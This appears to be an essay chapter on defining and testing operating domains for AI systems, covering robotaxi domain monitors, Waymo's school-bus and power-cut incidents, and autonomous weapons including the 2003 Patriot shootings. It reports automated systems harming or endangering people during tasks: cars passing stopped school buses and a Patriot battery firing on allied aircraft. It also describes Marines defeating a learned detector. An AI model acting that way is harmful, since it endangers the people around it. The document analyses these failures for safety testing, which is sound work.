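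Suppose a storm ended an hour ago and left 40 cm of water in one street. No rain is falling, visibility is good and the street lies within the boundary. Every statement in the table is true, so the car is still inside its domain when it drives into the water.

The table has no entry for water on the road. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute that the specification leaves out may take any value, so each omission widens the domain without anyone deciding to. If the maker instead excluded everything the table doesn't mention, the car could hardly leave its depot, because every street contains something unlisted. The maker can add a limit on water depth to deal with floods, but other conditions will still be missing from the table.

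### Checking the domain while driving

On the road, the software has to measure the current conditions, compare them with the declared ones and respond if they don't match. The comparison is the easy part, since for the robotaxi it consists of seven true-or-false checks. Most of the difficulty is in measuring the conditions and responding to a mismatch.

The car may have no sensor for an attribute, such as smoke in the air, to use Shakeri's example. Even where a sensor exists, he notes, methods for measuring the surroundings are largely unstandardised, so two makers with the same written limit on rain might stop their cars at different points in the same storm.

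People and objects are harder to measure than rain, because the car usually relies on a learned component to identify them. Koopman and Widen describe a component whose training images contained too few people in yellow clothing. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow directing traffic, or might not detect a person at all. It might also classify the yellow "keep out" tape around an emergency scene as flimsy plastic that the car can safely hit. If the domain excludes closed roads, the monitor then receives a report that the road is open and detects no violation.

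Engineers also have to choose how sensitive the monitor should be. Suppose a car is outside its domain for one minute in every 1,000, and its monitor detects 99% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a ten-hour day, the car will average about six minutes with a false alarm and 0.6 with a real one, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. An operator whose cars keep stopping for no reason will want a less sensitive monitor, which will miss more real exits from the domain. Uber made a similar choice before the Tempe crash when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

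When the car does detect that it has left its domain, it can hand over to a person or bring itself to a safe stop. A handover needs someone ready to take over, and driverless cars have no such person on board. Some can send a question to a remote assistant, but the assistant may answer wrongly.

Stopping has risks of its own. Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and that such interference often involves a car that has immobilised itself in a situation it can't handle. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had already stopped after hitting her. Pulling over is normally the cautious thing to do, but the car's software then lost track of her and moved the car to the side of the road with her underneath.

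Conditions may also change too suddenly for a car to avoid leaving its domain, for example when heavy rain starts despite a sunny forecast. Stopping doesn't take the car out of the rain, and the car has to drive well enough outside its domain to reach a place where it can stop. Its maker must therefore design and test for some conditions that the domain excludes.

### Safety beyond the declared limits

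Koopman and Widen conclude that safety cannot be limited to the operational design domain. Older definitions do limit it this way. A British defence standard, for example, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. This definition works when a person keeps the system in that environment, as a pilot does by not flying in extreme weather. But if a driverless car leaves its domain undetected and hits someone, its maker could truthfully say it had only claimed the car was safe inside that domain.

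They would therefore define safety to include enforcing the domain. The car should refuse to start a trip outside its domain, recognise when it has left, and respond acceptably even when conditions change without warning. They consider recognising the departure harder than stopping afterwards, because a learned component may have no representation of the feature that makes the new situation dangerous.

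A series of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system supports their concern, although those cars had drivers. Koopman and Widen count at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. In all the crashes, the system did not restrict its use to its operating domain and did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. The eventual recall did not concern a single fault that an engineer could reproduce.

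One proposal would remove the phrase about a given environment from the definition of a safety case and define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. Low overall risk would normally be one of several constraints. Another might require a car to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software estimates that a collision is unlikely. One practical advantage is that a tester can check the fire-engine rule without listing every emergency a fire engine might be driving to.

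Koopman and Widen's definition requires a car to be acceptably safe in any environment, but outside its domain the car doesn't have to complete the trip. It only has to detect the problem and reach a state of low risk. Since nobody can anticipate every environment, the car may have to do this in conditions its designers never described, so the regress over context identification is also an engineering problem. The definition puts the responsibility in the right place, but it doesn't give a maker a way to meet it.

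### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is software that checks, while a system is operating, whether conditions are still ones the system can handle. The robotaxi's seven checks form a simple monitor. Their weakness is that they treat each condition separately. Dusk, moderate rain and a speed of 55 km/h are each within the limits, but a camera may miss a pedestrian when all three occur together.

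Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, of the research institute fortiss in Munich, combine the conditions instead. They designed a monitor for an automated valet parking system, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the events that could lead to it. They use these events to identify the conditions that matter, including rain, light and speed.

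These conditions go into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one thing depends on others. As the car drives, the monitor enters the current weather, light and speed, and calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector. The calculation also reflects how well the training images covered relevant scenes and how consistent the detector is. The monitor can measure consistency by running the detector several times on the same image, with random parts of the detector switched off each time. If the results differ a lot, the detection is uncertain.

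The result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the network. Experts normally supply the initial probabilities, which engineers can then adjust with data from simulation or operation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance present their software as a proof of concept, so it is better evidence that engineers can build such a monitor than that the monitor prevents collisions.

They also let an algorithm refine the limits of the domain from simulated drives, and their example shows why someone should read its output. For a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain, with its lights at 80 lux, visibility of 1,000 metres and the sun above the algorithm's threshold angle, one printed rule puts the car outside the domain and another puts it inside. The list may contain a misprint, but a monitor that used it as printed could not classify the car consistently.

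### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Engineers usually define a system's operating domain early in development, when they know least about how the system will behave. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead propose collecting records of conditions that people have accepted as belonging to the domain, then using an algorithm to draw a boundary around them.

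Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. A new condition gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor. With a single attribute, the score for anchor *i* is

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where *x* is the new condition, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the recorded one and *σ*<sub>i</sub> sets how far the anchor's influence extends. The method then combines the scores for all *N* anchors:

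$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose the attribute is visibility, the records contain 500 and 600 metres, and *σ* is 50 metres for both. A visibility of 550 metres scores 0.61 for each anchor and 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85, overall. A visibility of 700 metres scores 0.14 for the nearer anchor and almost nothing for the other. If the threshold for membership is 0.8, the domain includes 550 metres but not 700.

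The algorithm gives an anchor more influence where the records are dense and less where they are sparse, so an isolated record adds little to the domain. If engineers also have records of conditions that must stay outside, the algorithm shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until each forbidden record scores below a chosen maximum. It sets the threshold using held-back records. With an allowed error rate of 10%, for example, a new condition of the same kind as the records has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly placed outside the domain.

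Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known shapes and then on a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. They used 622,110 recorded states as anchors for the part that advises pilots to climb or descend, and 385,925 for the part that advises them to turn. They drew a million test conditions for each part and compared the algorithm's classifications with the known domain.

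The derived domain was very cautious. More than 99% of the conditions it accepted belonged to the known domain, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted everything. But at the threshold for the 10% budget, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for climbing and descending, and 46% for turning. These rates are consistent with the budget, because it applies to conditions distributed like the records, and the test also included large regions that the recorded flights had never entered.

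The method did much better than a common alternative, the convex hull, which stretches around the records like a rubber band and so includes any hole in the middle. The researchers cut a region out of the climbing and descending data and treated it as forbidden. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, and the new method accepted 4.2%. When the researchers also supplied the new method with forbidden records, its acceptance rate fell to 0.55%.

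Christensen and colleagues warn that the derived domain shows where data are dense, which is not necessarily where the system is safe. If the records include many cars speeding past a school, the algorithm will put that behaviour inside the domain. They also haven't tested the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled records, and they describe the result as one piece of evidence within a broader safety argument. As a run-time monitor, the score could give early warning because it falls gradually as conditions move away from the records.

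The method is also limited to the attributes that people choose to record, which matters more for city driving. It can find an unsuspected combination of those attributes, but not an attribute that is missing from the data. If nobody records water depth, the algorithm cannot distinguish a flooded street from a dry one, and gives the flooded street a high score. Aviation is a favourable test because a short list of numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft. It is much harder to choose numbers that distinguish a police officer waving traffic through from a pedestrian waving to a friend.

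### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. On 17 October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo's cars after a media report about one that had passed a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were stopping, or beginning to stop, for a school bus and then driving on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. This software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and make it drive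 on to clear the path.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so that the software no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). At least four came after the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

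The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of the later events. On the morning of 12 January, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

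Investigations by NHTSA and the NTSB are still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It closed its first evaluation in favour of the new one, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had installed the fix. Waymo says that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin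 school bus*. CBS News reported that the NTSB's work would take 12 to 14 months, which would end in early 2027.

The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was longer. If there had been ten incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the four months after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by 40%. Bot Mutiny reports that the total is hidden in NHTSA's filing, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Comparing Waymo with human drivers is no easier. Waymo says that it performs better than human drivers around school buses, and that human drivers committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo vehicles, and nobody has published how often each group meets a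 stopped bus.

Waymo had written behaviour for school buses, so they were a declared context. In the autumn incidents that the recall describes, the cars recognised the bus but handled it wrongly. In the January incident, the car stopped correctly but could not determine whether the signals were active, and the person it relied on gave the wrong answer, so neither the car nor the person recognised the context. Changing the car's priorities could not have corrected that answer, which may help explain why a fix for the first fault did not end the violations.

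### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a fire caused a major power cut in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* reports that the cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles. These figures may be unreliable, because Head Topics is a news aggregator and its account of the January bus incident differs from the NTSB's. Head Topics says the remote assistant confirmed that no children were present, whereas the NTSB describes a question about the bus's signals.

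California drivers treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, so they stop and then go in turn. Waymo's cars stopped but didn't go. Most likely, they detected that something was wrong with the lights but responded badly. The software may instead have been unable to distinguish dark lights from lights that were hard to see, in which case the context was partly unrecognised. Head Topics doesn't give enough detail to rule this out.

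Whether Waymo's declared domain mentioned power cuts matters less, because the permissive assumption would have included them if it didn't. The danger was also foreseeable. In 2023 a line of Cruise cars came to a standstill in San Francisco, and Cruise blamed a phone network overloaded by a concert. Koopman and Widen cited the incident the following year and asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals.

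The power cut also exposed a weakness in the safe stop as a fallback. One car that waits too long at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens waiting at once can block streets that fire engines need. A tester who examines one car at one dark junction might reasonably pass it, because the harm depends on how many other cars are waiting too.

### How wide to make the domain

A narrow domain is much easier to test. The scale that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use has five levels of outdoor light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed, which makes 675 combinations. Some of these will never occur, but the scale also omits road layout and other road users. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, so showing it separately for every combination would take about 20 million runs. A domain limited to bright daylight, low speed and the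 mildest level of rain, fog and snow has one combination and needs only about 30,000. Testers could reduce the number of runs in the wider domain by assuming that similar conditions give similar results, but that assumption is less justified for systems with learned components.

A narrow operating domain makes the car less useful. A robotaxi that cannot drive in heavy rain leaves passengers without a ride when they most want one. Limits on place and time are easier to enforce than limits on weather, because checking them takes only a map or a clock.

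Waymo has several times narrowed its operating domain after failures by restricting where its cars drive. In spring 2026, some of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Daniel Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). In another recall, cars on faster roads detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not always stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). While Waymo worked on a fix, it removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas, Head Topics reports. Adding a water limit to the written domain would not have been enough, because the cars had already recognised the water. Keeping them off those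 roads meant relying less on how they responded to flooding.

The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo could have enforced this time limit as reliably as a geographic boundary, and the limit would have kept its cars away from most school buses whatever the cause of the violations. Austin's district said that Waymo refused. The company would have lost several hours of service every school day, and it maintained that its cars were already safer around buses than human drivers.

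A wider domain makes the car more useful, but the maker has to show that the car drives well in more kinds of conditions, including some that no tester has seen. A domain that covered every road at all times would have no boundary to monitor, and testers would again face the problem London and Danks began with, the lack of a specified context in which to test the car.

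## The three parts applied to autonomous weapons

A carmaker can keep its cars off flooded roads and out of snow, but an army has much less choice about where it fights, and its opponents want its weapons to fail. Even a munition that makes no decisions can work well in one place and badly in another, as an American rule on unexploded submunitions shows.

### A 1% limit for submunitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions. Each should explode when it lands, and those that don't can kill civilians for years afterwards. In January 2001 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, set a goal that new submunitions should work at least 99% of the time. In June 2008 a later secretary, Robert Gates, turned the goal into a limit on use, under which American forces would, after 2018, use only cluster munitions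 that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded across "the range of intended operational environments".

The function is to explode and the tolerance is 1%. The context is anywhere the armed forces intend to use the weapon, which makes the rule demanding. An impact fuze gets a sharp knock from a road but may not get a hard enough one from mud, snow or a branch. The US Congressional Research Service lists soft ground, vegetation, air temperature and the munition's age among the causes of failure. It also reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists often report 10 to 30%.

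The Israeli M85 submunition has a back-up device that should destroy it if the main fuze fails, and acceptance tests put its failure rate at around 1%. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern studied sites where M85s had landed and estimated that about 10% had failed (*M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, 2007). An American launcher with 12 M26 rockets, each holding 644 submunitions, scatters 7,728 in one salvo. At a 1% failure rate, about 77 would remain unexploded, and at 10%, about 773.

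Showing that a submunition meets the limit takes about 300 trials without a failure, since the rule is to run three times as many trials as the required interval between failures. The same confidence for rock, mud, snow and forest would take 300 trials on each. That is feasible because a submunition is cheap and nobody has to interpret the result.

The Department of Defense nevertheless dropped the limit on use before it took effect. In November 2017 the deputy secretary, Patrick Shanahan, let commanders keep using the existing stock until better munitions replaced it, and set no deadline. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells whose submunitions, by the Pentagon's figures, failed up to 2.35% of the time. The rule was clear and testable, but the stockpile could not meet it, and the department considered the weapons too useful to give up without a replacement.

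### From an aim point to a lawful target

Engineers can state the function of a guided bomb as hitting a set of coordinates. They measure its accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half the impacts. The US Air Force gives a figure of 5 metres for its JDAM guidance kit with satellite navigation and 30 metres without it. A bomb that lands on its coordinates has met this specification even if they are those of a hospital, because a person was responsible for choosing them.

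An autonomous weapon takes over at least part of that choice. Sometimes its function is still easy to specify. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which attack radar stations and jammers, generally by locking onto the strongest radio source in their field of view. A tester can set up two transmitters and check that the missile hits the stronger one. But most of these missiles cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian one, so a missile that strikes an airport may have worked exactly as designed. The article describes this as predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who fired the missile in a place where it could find both kinds of radar.

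The laws of war make the missing part of the function much harder to specify. Under the principle of distinction, a force may attack combatants and military objects but not civilians. A combatant who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is protected, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. The same person may therefore change from a lawful target to a protected person within a minute, with almost no difference visible on camera.

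Developers could replace the legal rule with one based on visible behavior, such as "do not fire at anyone with both hands raised". A tester could check that rule with mannequins. But a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his hands, and a soldier climbing out of a trench may raise his without surrendering. Adding exceptions would improve the rule, but it would still not fully match what the developers intend.

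Military testers face the same difficulty. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. "Attack only lawful targets" is too broad to test on a range, while the rule about raised hands covers too few of the situations that arise on a battlefield.

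One option is to restrict the weapon to targeting objects such as missiles, radars and aircraft. An object's legal status changes less often than a person's, and its shape, speed or radio signal may identify it. But the weapon still has to distinguish hostile objects from friendly ones, and a high score on a test of that ability can be misleading.

### The share of alarms that are right

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of hostile objects as hostile and 99% of friendly objects as friendly. When it labels an object hostile, the probability that it is right depends on the share *h* of hostile objects among everything it sees. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, yields

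$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99h}{0.99h + 0.01(1-h)}$$

The numerator is the share of all objects that are hostile and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the friendly objects that do so by mistake. For 100,000 objects, the results are:

| Share of objects that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
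| One in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| One in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. If a range test uses equal numbers of hostile and friendly objects, 99% of the alarms will be correct. If the army then uses the weapon where only one object in 1,000 is hostile, about 10 in every 11 alarms will be false.

A tolerance for such a weapon therefore has to limit mistakes on friendly objects separately. For 99% of alarms to be correct when one object in 1,000 is hostile, the classifier can mislabel only about one friendly object in 100,000 as hostile. Showing this would take a test on about 300,000 friendly objects with no false alarms.

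A second source of information can help, such as identification friend or foe (IFF), in which transponders on military aircraft answer a coded radio query. Suppose that hostile objects never answer correctly and friendly ones fail to do so 5% of the time. If the weapon attacks only objects that set off the classifier and don't answer correctly, the 999 false alarms in the last row fall to about 50 and all 99 correct ones remain. The share of correct alarms rises from 9% to 66%. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. A friendly aircraft whose damage makes it fly oddly might also have lost its transponder, and would fail both.

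How many mistakes of each kind to accept depends on the harm each kind causes. If a missile that gets through would kill ten people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the probability that the object is hostile exceeds one in six. On those numbers, a crew should fire on an alarm that is right 66% of the time and hold fire on one that is right 9% of the time. The calculation is less suitable for weapons that attack people, because the law does not simply weigh one death against another. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. It does not specify a probability at which doubt ends, so a tester cannot take the tolerance from it.

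### An opponent who changes the conditions

An opponent studies a weapon and tries to create the conditions in which it fails, whereas the rain that makes driving harder does not change in response to a car's software. The failure rate computed for the runway detector depended on how often each condition occurs, and in war the opponent can influence that. A detector that fails in one test condition out of 1,000 may fail most of the time once the opponent has discovered that condition and learned to reproduce it.

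A reliability figure can go out of date quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine began using it. Six weeks later the figure was 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The shell had not changed, but the earlier figure would have misled anyone who relied on it.

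Learned components give an opponent more ways to defeat a system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts a trial in which engineers spent several days training a robot's software to detect Marines walking around. They then asked eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The Marines needed only a day and no technical knowledge to find gaps in the software, although this is an anecdote about a prototype, and the engineers could have added such images to the training set afterwards.

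The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can ask colleagues to play the adversary, but they will find only some of the possible countermeasures, and a real adversary has more time and a stronger motive.

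An opponent may also want a weapon to attack the wrong target. Senator Gallego (2026) raised this in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. If an American weapon killed civilians or allied soldiers, the host country might withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace, so an opponent could gain by causing such an incident. A test plan that covers only the ways an opponent might protect its own forces would miss this.

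### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On the night of 22 to 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that hit the radar.

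In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and the lack of an IFF response. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and the friendly aircraft met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

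The battery was also operating without a second safeguard. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry called this autonomous operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed as well, so several checks that might have corrected the classification were missing at the same time.

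The crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the shot. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and hadn't prepared them to spot false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, but he had little information beyond the classification he was supposed to check.

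The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a summary published in January 2005. It praised the system's record against ballistic missiles, nine of which the Patriot had engaged. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,500 for each missile. The around 60 Patriot units in the area had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead a unit to fire on one.

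Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. But the Patriot had engaged only eleven targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of its targets were friendly. A regulator who saw only the first figure might consider the system extremely accurate. To show beforehand that the loss rate was below one in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly sorties without a loss, 1.5 times as many as the allies flew.

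The Board attributed part of the problem to a mismatch between the Patriot's intended use and its use in Iraq. Its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, when hostile objects are common and crews have seconds to respond. In Iraq the missiles came a few at a time among thousands of friendly flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control, and changing the software, displays and training to match. It also found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, a fault that exercises had already revealed but nobody had fixed in time.

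Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that before the F/A-18 shooting, the battery's system was in automatic firing mode with its launchers on standby. When what looked like a missile appeared, headquarters told the crew to make the launchers ready. They did, and the system fired without anyone ordering it to. In the Tornado case the crew trusted a wrong classification, whereas this crew lost track of which decisions they had left to the machine. Both cases would have satisfied a rule that merely requires a human operator.

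### Predictable enough to trust

A test result is useful to soldiers only if it helps them decide how far to rely on a weapon. Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust in their slides. Thin trust, which a soldier can have in a rifle, means expecting something to behave predictably and reliably in known contexts. Thick trust means understanding someone's motives well enough to expect them to act sensibly in a new situation. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training can't include every situation they will meet.

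Autonomous weapons fit neither kind of trust well. Roff and Danks consider machines that recognise changes of context and plan beyond an immediate goal. Such a machine may do something new even in a familiar setting, which weakens thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so a soldier cannot work out its reasons as he would a comrade's. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust. In their 2018 article, "Trust but Verify", they argue that existing methods of buying weapons and training soldiers give troops no way to develop the deeper trust they need.

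They suggest three remedies. A specialist could handle the weapon, as a handler works with a military dog. The weapon could train with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or the armed forces could change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands what the weapon is for. Each remedy gives soldiers experience of the machine's behaviour, which a certificate of reliability would not.

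*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* starts from a similar doubt about certificates but reaches a more permissive conclusion. It responds to the objection that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use lawfully by arguing that even a rifle has no single level of reliability. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest, still more in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. It may also work better for a marine who clears out the sand in the desert than for an untrained person on a clean range. The paper therefore argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user.

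Predictability also depends on the user. An owner can often tell what a dog will do when a stranger can't, and an engineer may foresee a machine's behaviour better than a soldier who has just received it. The article also argues that opaque systems can be reliable. Nobody can inspect the reasoning of a combat dog or a human soldier, yet armies depend on both. This challenges Roff and Danks, because it suggests that long experience of what a system does can partly replace knowledge of why it does it.

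Experience is a good substitute only if the system keeps behaving as it did when people gained that experience. A handler who has trained a dog for years in many places has evidence about a fairly stable animal, but a weapon may receive new software overnight or meet an opponent with a new tactic. Roff and Danks are therefore right that a record of predictable behaviour in known contexts does not by itself justify trust in new ones. But a weapon can be useful without entering entirely new contexts, and the argument for thick trust is much weaker for a system that only intercepts missiles over an empty sea.

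The Patriot cases support the emphasis on users, but they also show that training can do harm. What happened to the Tornado depended on what the Patriot crew knew and had learned to expect, which no test of the radar alone could have measured. The crew's training had encouraged them to trust the system, but a competent user has to know when a weapon is likely to be wrong. If the weapon has a learned component, even its engineers may not know this. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

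Testing across tasks, settings and users is also expensive because the combinations multiply, as they do when a maker widens a car's domain, but here testers also have to vary the crew. According to the article, a robotic rifleman will likely need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist. If the maker's own engineers fill those roles during the tests, the results will probably be better than an ordinary unit can achieve.

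### Testing and approval in the United States and Britain

Directive 3000.09 does not specify a failure rate. The 2023 text requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected and is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The Department of Defense leaves any numbers to its officials, including an under secretary who oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The same under secretary must oversee concrete, testable requirements for every non-AI part of a weapon. For the AI parts, the corresponding duty is to find testable requirements for putting the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy into practice, which is a much less definite task.

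Most of the control comes from approval. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This list covers the weapon's function and context well. Because it includes countermeasures, an opponent's new tactic can make an old approval obsolete even if nobody has changed the software. Officials still have to judge whether a difference is substantial.

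One exemption from the senior review covers systems that defend an occupied base against sudden or very large attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify. Such systems still go through testing and normal procurement, and missile defense leaves little time for other arrangements. But the events of 2003 are a reason to doubt that operator supervision and a restriction to objects are enough to make a system low-risk.

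The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Regular revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but the memorandum is also meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego asked what would happen to protections against friendly fire and manipulation if the department shortened its testing.

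The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes competing House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill. Both would require the Pentagon to update the directive, but the House version is less detailed.

American doctrine may also be moving towards a smaller role for the operator. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance revised in April 2026 that covers possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the guidance is about a possible future. If such systems are used, the operators monitoring them will be in much the same position as the Patriot crews,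 and tests will have to measure whether operators can detect a wrong decision in the time they have.

The 2025 guidebook advises testers on how to do such work. Its premise is that when no human operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who design, develop and test the system. It recommends testing in repeated rounds and adding up the evidence, with simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to stage. It also advises testers to attack the system as an opponent would and to continue testing after the armed forces accept it. One of its methods is to certify a system for particular tasks rather than claim that it is reliable in general.

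The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon, has gone further and proposed licensing adaptive systems based on evidence. A licence could begin with one task in one setting and expand as the system's record grows, which suits a machine whose abilities change. The evidence is hard to get because, unlike a driverless taxi, which drives in real traffic every day, a weapon in peacetime is mostly used against friendly forces acting as the enemy. If the system continues to learn, the licensing authority would also have to decide how much of its old record still counts.

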